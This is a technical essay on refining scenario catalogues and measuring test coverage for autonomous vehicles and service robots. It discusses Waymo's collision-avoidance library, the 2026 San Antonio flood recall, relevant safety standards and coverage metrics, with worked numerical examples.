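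Analysts next reconstruct the event. A test vehicle's logs contain positions and speeds, but crashes between human drivers are harder to use. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) note that police reports and later investigations lack detail about movements before the impact, and crash databases miss some kinds of collision. They also use recordings from studies of ordinary driving, which include near-crashes.

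When a driver takes over, the test doesn't show what would have happened otherwise, so engineers simulate the same situation without the takeover to see whether the car would have crashed. The result depends partly on how they assume other road users would have reacted.

The analysts can then compare the reconstruction with the catalogue:

| What they find | Change to the catalogue |
|---|---|
| An entry fits, and a simulation from its parameters ends as the recording did | None; keep the recording as a test |
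| An entry fits, except that one value is outside its range | Widen the range |
| An entry fits, but the simulation ends differently | Look for a missing parameter |
| The car did what the entry prescribes and still caused trouble | Correct the expected behaviour |
| No entry fits | Write a new one |

For example, if the real car slid on wet leaves at the pedestrian crossing but the simulated car stopped in time, the scenario definition lacks a parameter for the road's grip.

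A decision to leave a scenario definition unchanged also needs a written reason. Three analysts may each dismiss a similar event as a one-off, and without a record nobody will notice that it has happened three times.

### Recordings that match no category

The simplest way to find new kinds of event is to define each category by conditions that software can check. The definition of a cut-in, for example, might require another vehicle to move from the next lane into the car's lane, less than 50 m ahead. The software compares each recording with all the definitions and sends a person any that match none. This works well when definitions are narrow, but a broad one, such as "a pedestrian enters the road", matches almost anything a pedestrian does, so the software can miss new kinds of pedestrian event.

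Many programs assign each recording to the most similar category. A classifier trained to sort recordings into 20 categories will put every recording in one of them unless its designers add a "none of these" option. Classification trees, which sort recordings by a series of questions, also need an "other" branch.

A small example shows the harm. A pedestrian steps off the kerb at 1 m/s, gets 3 m into the road, turns round and walks back at the same speed. Measured once a second, the distance *x* from the kerb is 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0 m. Suppose the only pedestrian entry in the catalogue describes someone who walks straight across at a constant speed *v*, so that *x* = *vt*. The speed that fits the recording best, by the method of least squares, is

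*v* = Σ*tx* / Σ*t*² = 27/91 ≈ 0.3 m/s

The database now contains a very slow walker who is 1.8 m into the road after six seconds, although the real pedestrian was back on the kerb by then. The illustrative range for walking speed at this crossing was 0.5 to 2.5 m/s, so an analyst may conclude that the range is too narrow and lower its minimum to 0.3 m/s. The catalogue would then have changed in response to field data but would still have no entry for people who turn back. The false slow walker also distorts the distribution of speeds.

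The team could have noticed the problem from the poor fit. The constant-speed description differs from the pedestrian's recorded position by 1.25 m (root mean square), and by 2.1 m at the turning point. If pedestrians who walk straight across deviate by about 0.2 m, a limit of 0.5 m would have flagged this recording for human review. A stricter limit would catch more unusual recordings, but it would also send analysts many with nothing unusual except sensor noise.

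A single recording that fits the existing scenario categories poorly may be an error, so it helps to group such recordings by similarity and look for repeats. For example, if recordings show five people turning back at the same crossing, that is a good reason to add a category, and the recordings provide its first parameter values.

However, matching relies on what the car's own software recorded. If the tracking software loses the pedestrian as they turn back and then registers them as a new person, the log shows one pedestrian walking out and another walking back, both at a steady 1 m/s. Each of these tracks may match the existing entry perfectly. Analysts therefore also need to look at some of the raw video, including video from recordings that matched.

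### Waymo's testing library in 2022

Kusano and colleagues describe how Waymo applied this process before it began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The method covers urgent conflicts that somebody else starts, as when a driver runs a red light or a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. Waymo uses other methods to assess sensor failures and conflicts that the car itself starts.

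The library began with a structured vocabulary for road users, their manoeuvres, their starting and ending positions, and traffic signs and signals. Engineers combined these terms and removed combinations that the operating domain excludes or that cannot lead to a conflict. They checked the rest against national crash databases to make sure they covered every known type of crash. They also considered "salient factors", such as a low sun, a steep hill or an object that blocks the view.

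Waymo based its scenario library for San Francisco and central Phoenix on the one for its existing service in the suburbs east of Phoenix. It dropped scenarios that no longer applied, such as those at roundabouts, and looked for situations that would be new or more frequent in a dense city. The old library included scooter riders who travelled along the road like vehicles or over crossings like pedestrians, but too few who start on a crossing and suddenly leave it. Engineers therefore staged that manoeuvre on a closed course, with a parked pickup truck blocking the car's view. They also added pedestrians who break away from a crowd and one who jumps from the back of a delivery truck.

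The resulting set had more than 13,000 scenarios. Waymo then checked it against 419 events from its road tests. In each event, a test driver had taken over, another road user had started the conflict, and the simulation without the takeover ended in a collision. The set did not cover 106 of these events (25%), so Waymo added scenarios for them. Vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways accounted for 46 of the 106.

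Kusano and colleagues take this as evidence that the library already covered most such conflicts and that the feedback loop is still important. Both conclusions are fair. The reviewers examined only events with a simulated collision, so the 25% doesn't measure the share of all driving that the library misses. But a collision-avoidance library exists to cover those events, and a quarter is a lot to miss after a systematic search by a company with over ten years of road tests. They also write that the process "converges" to a representative set, but a single review can't establish that. It would take a falling share of uncovered events across several reviews that use the same definition of "covered".

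The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur in traffic, because Waymo wanted to compare its car with a simulated driver rather than estimate a crash rate from the library. This reference driver is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict, a standard that no real driver meets all the time. The car had to do at least as well as the reference driver at avoiding both collisions and serious injuries, for vehicles as a whole, for pedestrians and cyclists as a whole, and within 35 narrower groups of scenarios. Judging the groups separately prevents good results with cars from offsetting bad results with cyclists.

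This purpose also determines which scenarios Waymo adds. A scenario that the reference driver always survives, or never does, reveals little about the difference between two drivers. Engineers therefore vary the reference driver's reaction time and use a statistical test to see whether the failure rates in a group differ. Suppose a faster version fails in 20% of a group's scenarios and a slower one in 30%. With 50 scenarios in the group, the test statistic is

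*z* = (0.30 − 0.20) / √(0.20 × 0.80 / 50) ≈ 1.77

This *z* is below 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, so Waymo would collect more scenarios for the group. With 100 scenarios and the same illustrative failure rates, *z* is 2.5 and the group is large enough. A library that grows this way has many borderline cases. If a car fails in 2% of them, nobody can infer from that how often it will crash on the road.

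The fixed set lets engineers compare one software version with the next on the same scenarios. Generating new tests for each version reveals more surprises but makes such comparisons difficult. Waymo used other methods to look for surprises, including simulations of new software on large amounts of recorded driving, and added the findings to the library.

This account is four years old, and Kusano and colleagues expected the method to keep changing. In September 2026, Waymo wrote that its system undergoes a formal safety review before deployment and referred readers to a paper with the acceptance criteria. The rest of the announcement covers crash and injury rates. It does not give the library's current size or update the figure of 106 in 419. An updated figure would be more useful than the size for judging whether the library is approaching completeness.

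### What fleet data can count

Fleet recordings are useful for measuring how often ordinary events occur. Waymo's test vehicles recorded eight to nine times as many pedestrians in San Francisco and central Phoenix as in the Phoenix suburbs. Ten-second periods with more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as likely in San Francisco. Scooter and skateboard riders who passed within 3 m at more than 5 m/s were 17 times as frequent in the two city areas. A team can use such counts to decide which entries in a scenario definition deserve more detail, and can take realistic speeds and accelerations from the same recordings.

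Kusano and colleagues found too few conflicts during data collection, so they substituted situations that might lead to one. For instance, they used pedestrian density as a proxy for the likelihood that a group would cross in front of the car. This is a reasonable way to decide what to test, but it doesn't measure how often the conflict occurs. Suppose one close scooter pass in 100,000 leads to a conflict in the suburbs, but only one in 300,000 does in the city, where riders are more used to traffic. Seventeen times as many passes in the city would then produce fewer than six times as many conflicts.

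More driving helps only up to a point. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's safety analysis covered 270 million driverless miles in the Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco metropolitan areas, and the company estimated that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. This is strong evidence about overall safety in those five areas, but much weaker evidence about any one scenario, and it can't be used to estimate how often local dangers occur in other cities.

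Averages per mile can also mislead because some dangers come in clusters. On 20 May 2026, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. One Waymo car needed recovery and, in the company's words, "a handful" of others were held up, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). These incidents are a tiny rate when divided by the fleet's annual mileage, but they affected several cars at once. A team that treats them as independent events will underestimate how much help the fleet may need in one storm.

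The fleet's own behaviour also affects the counts. More drivers cut in front of a car that leaves long gaps, so a software change can affect how often cut-ins occur even if the other drivers are the same. A team should therefore store the software version and the operating limits with each count.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

Waymo's recall notice to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes an empty car that came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood washed it into Salado Creek in San Antonio, where Waymo had started its service only in February, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

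Waymo says that on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water. The fault therefore lay in the car's response, since it had detected the water. Waymo left the cause field blank, so the cause could be a poor depth estimate, a rule that allows slow driving through water, or something else.

The library of 2022 would not have contained this event, whatever its size, because no other road user started the conflict. It belongs in a different part of the catalogue. A refined entry might look like this:

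- **Functional scenario:** the car approaches a flooded section of road and can't be sure that it is shallow enough to cross.
- **Parameters:** approach speed, depth, speed of the current, length of the flooded section, the distance at which the water becomes visible, and the presence of a vehicle close behind.
- **Expected behaviour:** the car stops before the water and leaves any passable lane clear.

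The approach speed determines how early the car has to recognise the water. At 40 mph, or 17.9 m/s, a car that reacts in 1 second and brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road needs about 58 m to stop. At 25 mph, it needs about 27 m. Simulations of this entry would show whether the sensors can judge water at the longer distance. If they can't, the car has to approach more slowly in heavy rain.

Writing, testing and validating all this takes time. Kusano and colleagues allowed several weeks just to run one new software version through the collision-avoidance library. But Waymo restricted the operating domain on the day of the accident, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles.

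NHTSA lists the recalled product as the driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026". Those changes to where and when the system may drive are the entire interim remedy, so the operating domain is in effect part of the product. NHTSA did not treat the restriction as the full remedy. In its acknowledgement letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, it marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report describing the remedy.

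A restriction like this one can be imposed quickly, without first understanding the fault. But it depends on predicting where the water will be, and it doesn't settle what the car should do when it reaches water. The prediction failed exactly a month after the accident, when a Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in the Atlanta storm of 20 May before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert. Waymo uses these alerts to plan its operations, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. The company then suspended service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. It was still working on software to improve how the cars handle flooded roads.

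By November, at least one car did stop at the water. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo that halted on the 18th in front of water spouting from manholes in San Francisco, blocking one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several robotaxis caused traffic jams that day and that the company paused its service in the city.

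These events show that "stop before the water" is an incomplete definition of the right behaviour. In a flooded city, a blocked lane can delay an ambulance, so the entry has to include where the car stops and how it gets out of the way. The York team faced a similar question when it rated a stationary office robot as safe but inefficient. The events don't show whether the final remedy has reached the cars, because the recall concerns higher-speed roads and a car may have stopped on a city street before the recall too. For comparison, Waymo did describe new software for a later recall over freeway construction zones, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, but it recalled cars again in November after they drove into closed lanes, as Chen (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

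Waymo may have had an earlier chance to revise the scenario. About two weeks before the San Antonio accident, another of its empty vehicles became stranded in floodwater elsewhere in the city, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Waymo to resume service in San Antonio after two flooding incidents*. The chronology in the recall form begins on 20 April and doesn't include this event. Waymo may have examined it and found a different cause, or the road may have had a lower speed limit. But an analyst who filed it under the existing category "vehicle needs recovery" would have overlooked the floodwater.

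Restricting where cars may drive cuts off the data needed to replace the restriction. Cars that stay away from flood-prone roads record fewer floods, even though the weather is the same. A team could later mistake the low count for evidence of low risk and lift the restriction. To prevent this, the team can keep the entry for the flooding scenario, as with any retired scenario, and add the tests that the software must pass before the cars may return. Recordings for those tests can come from vehicles with trained drivers or from runs through water on a closed course.

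### What standards and laws require

Several standards and laws require companies to watch what their vehicles do in service. They differ in how far they connect the results to the scenarios:

| Text | Status in late 2026 | What it requires or recommends after an event |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 34502 | Voluntary; 2022 edition | A process for finding and testing critical scenarios, intended for product development and for motorways |
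| ISO 21448 (SOTIF) | Voluntary; 2022 edition | A field monitoring process, planned before release, and an evaluation of any new hazard it finds |
| UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products | Voluntary; third edition, 2023 | Measurements that show whether claims in the safety case still hold, and revision of the case when they don't |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Adopted June 2026 | An audited safety management system, with monitoring and reporting in service |
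| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Law since 2022 | Reports to the authorities on safety-critical events, and regular reports on performance |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Passed May 2024; the government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027 | Government monitoring of how authorised vehicles perform, and inspectors who investigate incidents |

The UN regulation adopted on 24 June is not yet in force. Countries have at least six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new regulation, so this one can't take effect before late December.

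ISO 21448 comes closest to requiring developers to update scenario definitions after events in the field. When field monitoring reveals a flood scenario that nobody had considered, the scenario moves from area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to area 2 (known and hazardous), and the developer has to deal with it. ISO 34502 describes how to turn the hazard into test scenarios, but its motorway examples need adapting to a flooded city street.

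UL 4600 starts from the safety case. Suppose a developer claims that its cars do not enter water they can't cross. It has to choose a measurement that would show if the claim were false, such as the number of times a car drives into water it has flagged as possibly too deep, and set a limit. If the limit is zero, a single event is enough to reopen the safety argument. This is a better trigger than a collision because it also counts cars that drive through the water unharmed. But it only covers water that the car flagged, so the developer needs a second measurement for water that the sensors missed.

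The laws focus on reporting, which lets authorities compare events across companies in a way no single developer can. The guidelines that preceded the UN regulation listed supplying new scenarios to a shared database as one purpose of monitoring. A flood in San Antonio could then become a test for a company that has never driven in Texas. But a report describes an event, and someone still has to work out its parameters, so the revised scenario may come long after the reporting deadline.

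US federal law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists, which is why the public knows so much about the San Antonio car. The recall form has fields for the defect, its cause, the chronology and the remedy, but none for a scenario definition, so a company can complete it without showing that the event has changed its tests.

An auditor could close much of this gap by asking the developer about an event from the field. The developer should be able to produce the recording, the catalogue entry before and after the change, the name of whoever approved the change, and the first test results for the new version. If the event led to no change, the developer should be able to give the reason.

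## Refinement for robots outside road traffic

Developers of delivery, warehouse, care, farm and inspection robots can use the same refinement loop as developers of autonomous vehicles, but each iteration usually gives them less evidence. Waymo could check its scenario library against national crash databases and its own road tests, but a care home with one robot and the small company that supplied it have nothing comparable.

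### Few robots and unlike sites

If a dangerous situation arises once in 10,000 hours of work, a thousand robots that each work 2,000 hours a year will meet it about 200 times a year. A single robot will meet it about once in five years, and by then its software and surroundings will probably have changed.

Teams with small fleets therefore have to learn more from ordinary work and near misses. Shutske, in *Autonomous Agricultural Tractors*, calls a count of operating hours only a start, because it doesn't show which situations the machine encountered or how its safety functions performed. Shutske suggests pooling anonymous data from machines with the same use and sensors, such as tractors that till with LiDAR. For aged care, *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends logging docking success, false speech activations and alert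 rates. A team can use such counts to detect a problem but not to find its cause, such as a laundry trolley that blocks the charger every Tuesday.

Companies can pool their test records only if they all record the same things. ARRNet's *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure* (2025), written for farm robots, has testers record the lighting and ground conditions, the type and position of each obstacle, the detection distance, and any missed or false detections. A company could check another company's records in this form against its own list of obstacles.

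Researchers who try out robots in public rarely share what went wrong. Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) say in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* that academic publishing gives researchers little reason to do so, and that groups therefore repeat one another's mistakes. Liang's team compiled a checklist of 48 topics from its own trials and revised it after interviewing six other researchers. The checklist covers how to prepare and run a trial, so it can't replace a catalogue of dangerous situations.

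One of their own trials shows that a robot's record at one site may be a poor guide to its performance at the next. Sydney Thompson had used the same robot several times before taking it to a university rotunda. More people came than expected, the robot moved more than usual, and after several hours a motor overheated. Rain, which mainly affects grip and visibility for a car, changed how the crowd behaved, as people stood around inside instead of walking through. Developers should therefore check entries from an earlier site at the new one before relying on them.

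### Contact with people and changing tasks

Unlike cars, some care robots have to touch people to do their job. MammoBot, a two-armed robot under development in York, supports patients who lack the upper-body strength to hold the positions needed for a breast X-ray. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) mapped the procedure with clinicians and patient representatives. They then looked for steps that the robot might omit, or might perform without a reason, too early, too late, or with the wrong value, such as too much force.

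Many of the hazards in the analysis came from bad timing or a misunderstanding of what the robot was doing, even though no component had failed. For example, the arms become less rigid at the end of a session, a few seconds before the support team takes over. If the arms loosened while the team was still across the room, the patient could fall. The analysis led to new and revised safety requirements while the robot was still a prototype.

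Because developers can't test the limits of safe support on patients, the MammoBot team used a 50 kg mannequin with force sensors. The tests confirmed that the robot needed two arms and helped the team decide how strong they should be. A mannequin doesn't flinch or lean away from a cold surface, so these tests can't cover scenarios in which a patient does.

Bystanders also affect what developers learn. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes studies in which children discovered they could play with a robot's sensors and in which passers-by in Tallinn freed delivery robots stuck in snow. When someone frees a robot, its log may record only a short stop, so its developers may miss the failure.

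Tasks often change after the developer has left the site. If a farmer replaces a 3 m implement with a 6 m one, the new implement reaches 1.5 m further on each side, and somebody standing at a previously safe distance from the tractor may now be in its path. A warehouse may move a robot from the night shift to the day shift, when people are picking goods in the same aisles. The customer knows about these changes first, so the developer needs an agreed way to hear about them before the new work begins.

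### Situation coverage

With so little data from service, developers need another way to see what they have not tested. In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) propose measuring how many different kinds of situation a robot has met in its tests. Developers list the elements of a situation, give each a few values, and mark off each combination of values that a test exercises. They revise the list when they discover a missing value or element.

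Their example is a simulated car at a junction. Roads can leave the junction in any of four directions, which gives 2<sup>4</sup> − 1 = 15 shapes, including a dead end. The four kinds of road user are cars, bicycles, heavy goods vehicles and pedestrians. Requiring the car to meet each shape and each kind of road user at least once gives 15 + 4 = 19 cases to cover, while requiring it to meet every kind of road user at every shape gives 15 × 4 = 60.

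The team also has to decide when a situation counts as covered. A "macro" measure is based only on the set-up, so a map with a lorry and a crossroads is enough. A "micro" measure requires the car to interact with the lorry at the crossroads. This is better evidence, but it's harder to arrange because the car and the lorry may never reach the crossroads at the same time.

Each tick also relies on the assumption that the robot behaves, or at least fails, in the same way throughout a box, which Alexander and colleagues call a uniformity hypothesis. This assumption can easily be false. A car that doesn't allow for the time a lorry needs to clear a junction may fail only at certain speeds and angles of approach, and a team could tick all 60 boxes without testing those speeds and angles. Alexander and colleagues therefore suggest filling each box several times, perhaps ten, with varied runs. They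 also want developers to use situation coverage alongside other measures.

An illustrative grid for a robot tractor shows what happens when the list changes:

| Element | First list | Added after a field trial |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Starting; driving straight; turning at the edge of the field | |
| Person | Nobody; standing in the field; walking in the field | Walking on the farm road beside it |
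| Ground | Dry; wet | |
| Air | Clear; dusty | |
| Second machine | | Absent; present |

The first list has 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. The tractor raises no dust on wet ground, so the team removes the nine combinations that include both and keeps 27. The team's tests cover 18 of the 27, or 67%.

During a field trial, the team sees people using the farm road. Adding them as a fourth value for "person" expands the grid to 36 boxes, and coverage falls to 50%. The team also learns that two tractors will sometimes share a field. Adding the number of tractors as a new element doubles the grid to 72 boxes, and coverage falls to 25% because every earlier test used one tractor.

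The team has lost no tests and knows more than before, yet its coverage score has dropped by more than half. A coverage figure therefore means little without the version of the list used to calculate it. A coverage target of 90% also gives the team a reason not to add anything to the list.

Ten runs in each of the 72 boxes make 720 runs, which take 120 hours at ten minutes each. A simulator can complete them in a few days, but field tests on a farm may have to fit into a short gap between harvest and sowing. Developers who test in the field therefore have to choose which boxes to fill first.

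### Choosing which boxes to test

Risk is an obvious basis for the choice. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) combines five elements, each with two values, into a grid of 32 situations for a drone that inspects a mine. In total darkness, the simulated drone flew part of its route and then hit a bar.

In *Targeting the Right Situations* (October 2026), Proma tested whether focusing on risky situations finds more faults. She planted faults in five versions of the drone's control software and ran each version in ten random situations and ten risky ones. To score risk, she combined experts' rules using fuzzy logic, which allows a tunnel to be partly narrow or partly dark. Only situations scoring above 0.7 counted as risky. The faults showed up in 48 of the 50 risky runs (96%) and 12 of the 50 random ones (24%).

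The difference is large, but Proma gives no failure rate for the unmodified drone in the risky situations. The drone in the 2025 study crashed in the dark without a planted fault, so darkness alone may explain some of the 48 detections. The experts' rules also limit what the method can add to a catalogue. If nobody has realised that dust is dangerous, dusty tunnels get a low score and the filter removes them.

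Earlier comparisons were less favourable to guided testing. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* found it only very slightly better than random testing at detecting planted faults. The grid is more clearly useful for showing people which combinations they have left out.

### Trials that changed a robot's hazards or scenarios

Field tests of farm machines in Japan exposed hazards that a desk analysis had missed. Konya and Kikuchi (2024) review this work from about a decade ago in *Risk Analysis, Safety Assurance Requirements, and Safety Evaluation Test*. Analysts first used the machines' specifications to list hazards, such as a machine leaving its route or a user falling while climbing off. Researchers then observed two robot tractors working across six adjacent fields, a rice transplanter, and two combine harvesters about 10 m apart in one field. A user supervised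 from the field's edge.

One tractor steered badly while turning and almost left the field. The desk list already included leaving the route, so the trial added a place and a likely cause. Other events were not on the list. Thunderstorms threatened the transplanting work, a harvester stopped because the battery of its satellite-positioning base station ran low, and the supervisor couldn't see a harvester's status light from the left. The desk list gave input errors and failures as the causes of collisions between machines, but the harvesters came close to each other simply because their working speeds changed.

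The researchers then assigned protective measures to the hazards. For the steering problem, these included an automatic stop when the tractor leaves its route or work area, clearer status signals, user training and warning signs for passers-by. Konya and Kikuchi do not report repeating the same trials with the measures in place.

A simulation of a factory robot exposed a different kind of gap. In *SASSI*, Lesage and Alexander (2021) studied a robot arm that carries parts between a workbench and a welder. They replaced its safety cage with a sensor that stops the arm when somebody enters. Their hazard analysis assumed that an unsafe command, such as moving while a person is in the way, would precede each hazard. They tested this assumption in 6,000 simulated runs, which took about 30 hours on a laptop.

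The assumption was wrong. In some runs, the operator collided with an arm that wasn't moving. The analysis listed no unsafe command for this because it had not treated the operator's movement as a control action. The arm also broke its speed limits without any of the monitored warning signs, and it could reach outside the cell and hit somebody there. Lesage and Alexander identify these gaps but do not publish a corrected analysis. Guided searches did no better than random ones, probably because the set-up was so hazardous that almost any search would find dangerous situations.

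The best recent example comes from a company that makes four-legged inspection robots. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) started with five scenarios based on real use, such as narrow corridors and cluttered spaces. A search program then moved and resized the obstacles to bring the robot closer to them. In the modified scenarios, one experimental navigation algorithm completed 40.3% of missions and a newer one 71.2%. The comparison is biased towards the newer algorithm because the search had produced tests that exploited the older one's weaknesses.

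Feedback from the company's engineers also changed which parts of a scenario could vary. For a standard doorway, moving the obstacles makes little sense, but the robot may see the same door differently from another starting point. Khatiri and colleagues therefore added the starting position as a scenario parameter that the search could change. The company then used the tool for six months on its released software and four candidates for the next version. Eight engineers reported in a survey that the tool found weaknesses that manual tests had missed, but the performance results are confidential.

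There is little published evidence of completed refinement cycles. A complete account would include the original list of scenarios, the event that changed it, the new entry and a retest of the changed robot. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) comes close. It scores the risks of a mobile robot at its site, then scores them again with protective measures, but the second scores are estimates. All but two of them fall to the lowest value it reports. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) evaluated a park-cleaning robot, an underpass-cleaning robot and a library assistant on site twice each. They revised their performance measures between rounds, which is useful but differs from revising a catalogue of scenarios. Companies may complete such cycles routinely without publishing them.

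### What the standards cover when the site or task changes

In 2025, ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, had its first major revision since 2011 (Control Design, *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, 2025). It covers both the robots and their integration into a workplace. A committee member writing in ELE Times explains that "collaborative" describes an application rather than a robot. So an arm assessed for handing over cardboard boxes needs a new assessment before it hands over knives, even if the arm is unchanged.

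ISO 13482 covers service robots in personal and commercial use, including their physical contact with people. It excludes industrial and medical applications, so a robot that moves from a hotel to a factory needs a different standard. According to ISO, a second edition is in the approval phase and will replace the 2014 edition.

Legged robots have had no standard of their own for industrial sites. IEEE (2025) notes that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stays upright without active control. The usual emergency stop cuts power, which may make a humanoid fall on someone. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is still a committee draft and will cover balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* describes a three-year timeline for the standard, beginning in July 2025.

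The draft covers robots "used as intended" and misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. It doesn't cover the particular hazards of some places, including nuclear sites, underground sites and potentially explosive atmospheres. A legged robot that inspects pumps in an ordinary hall could therefore lose part of its safety basis if its owner sends it next door to look for a gas leak. Part 2 will cover the integration of these robots into particular applications, where many changes of task will arise.

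Moving a robot into a public place can also invalidate its old tests. Industrial standards test whether a sensor detects people by using cylinders and cones that represent bodies or legs, some covered in material as dark as black corduroy trousers. Memmesheimer and colleagues explain that these standards assume healthy adult workers who have learned about the risks, and cover harm to only one person at a time. Safety experts had to adapt the industrial procedures for the park, underpass and library, because a child may not recognise the danger or be able to get out of the way.

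## Measuring how well a catalogue covers its operating domain

Coverage is the share of a stated set of situations that recordings, scenarios or tests contain. A figure such as "90% coverage" can therefore answer at least three different questions, and a team can do well on one and badly on another. The examples below are for the pedestrian crossing:

| Question | Example of a gap | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
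| Do the recordings cover the operating domain? | The car will work all year, but the team recorded only in summer | Record in winter |
| Do the scenarios cover the recordings? | Five recorded pedestrians turn back, and no entry describes them | Add a category |
| Do the tests cover the scenarios? | The entry allows walking speeds up to 2.5 m/s, but no test exceeds 1.5 m/s | Run faster tests |

### Two types of coverage on German motorways

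De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, distinguish two types of coverage. Type I is how fully the collected scenarios cover the relevant aspects of the ODD, and type II is how fully they cover the relevant aspects of the driving data. A low type I score can result from missing recordings or from missing categories, so a team needs the type II score to tell which.

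To measure type I coverage, the team describes the ODD with tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle alongside on the left". For every pairing of a tag with a scenario category, it counts the scenarios *N*, up to a chosen limit *n*:

Coverage = Σ min(*n*, *N*) / (*n* × number of tags × number of categories)

The limit prevents 100,000 examples of following another car from making up for a shortage of lane changes.

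De Gelder and colleagues tried this on the highD drone recordings of German motorways, with 18 tags and 10 categories. Coverage was 100% for *n* = 10, meaning that each of the 180 pairings of tag and category had at least ten scenarios. For *n* = 100, coverage calculated from their counts is 96.6%, because nine pairings have fewer than 100 scenarios. In eight of the nine, the tested car changes lanes while another vehicle is alongside it or is also changing lanes. A team would particularly want examples of these situations, so the list of pairings with too few scenarios is more useful than the coverage score.

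One measure of type II coverage is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. If *M* is the number of scenarios under way at a given moment, the general formula is

Coverage = Σ min(*n*, *M*) / (*n* × number of moments)

With *n* = 1, the ten categories covered about 75% of the driving time. During the rest, either there was no other vehicle or no vehicle was doing anything the categories describe. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" raised the score to 100%, but a vehicle in the next lane could have been doing something important that the new category doesn't describe. De Gelder and colleagues warn that a catalogue with only two entries, "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road", would also score 100%.

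They therefore also measure the share of relevant road users who play a main part in at least one scenario. For vehicles ahead in the same lane, the share was 100% within 10 m of the tested car but lower within 15 m. In a traffic jam, the second vehicle ahead can be within 15 m, and none of the ten categories gives it a main part. Yet the tested car may hit that vehicle in a cut-out, when the first vehicle ahead leaves the lane. The share fell substantially when they included vehicles in other lanes or behind the car. A stricter version of the measure also checks whether a road user is part of a scenario for the whole time that they are relevant.

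Errors in detecting scenarios distort all these scores. If the software reports cut-ins that never happened, type II coverage rises, and if it misses real ones, coverage falls.

Raising one type of coverage can also lower the other, so a score can fall even when the catalogue improves, as with the robot tractor's grid. Suppose a team adds an eleventh category to describe something that happened only twice. Type II coverage may improve, but with 18 tags and *n* = 10, type I coverage falls from 100% to at most 92.7%, because the new category can have no more than two scenarios for each tag.

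A catalogue can have high coverage even if its descriptions lack necessary detail. De Gelder and colleagues call having enough detail "completeness" and again distinguish two types: whether the data contain all relevant details of the ODD, and whether the scenarios describe all relevant details in the data. A later review, *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), describes coverage as breadth and completeness as depth. Its example is the colour of the vehicle ahead, which a scenario has to include only if the tested system responds to it. The cut-in entry that left out the other vehicle's braking was incomplete in this sense. Neither work offers a measure of completeness, but comparing the outcomes of recorded scenarios with those of their simplified versions partly measures it.

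Both types of coverage are measured against the ODD as defined. De Gelder and colleagues note that a vehicle must be safe in the conditions it actually meets, which ISO 34503 calls the target operational domain. They leave open how to measure the difference between that domain and the ODD. If a car's ODD excludes flooded roads, full coverage of the ODD provides no evidence about what happens when the car reaches one.

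### Whether the tests cover the scenarios

*Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 simulated runs achieved 100% coverage of five parameters: the car's speed, the pedestrian's or cyclist's speed, the angle of approach, the initial distance and the time of appearance. The study divides the parameters' ranges into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 intervals and measures coverage of each parameter separately. Nine well-chosen runs could achieve the same score, because no parameter has more than nine intervals. But the intervals form 15,120 combinations, and 1,000 runs can reach at most about 7% of them.

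*WM-Cov* (2026) adds pairs to the calculation, on the grounds that failures often arise from a combination of context and behaviour. Its score is

Coverage = α × (weighted average for single properties) + (1 − α) × (coverage of selected pairs)

where α is between 0 and 1. If tests cover every single property but only 40% of the pairs, the score with α = 0.5 is 70%. It's better to report the two parts separately, since someone who sees only the 70% can't tell that most pairs are untested.

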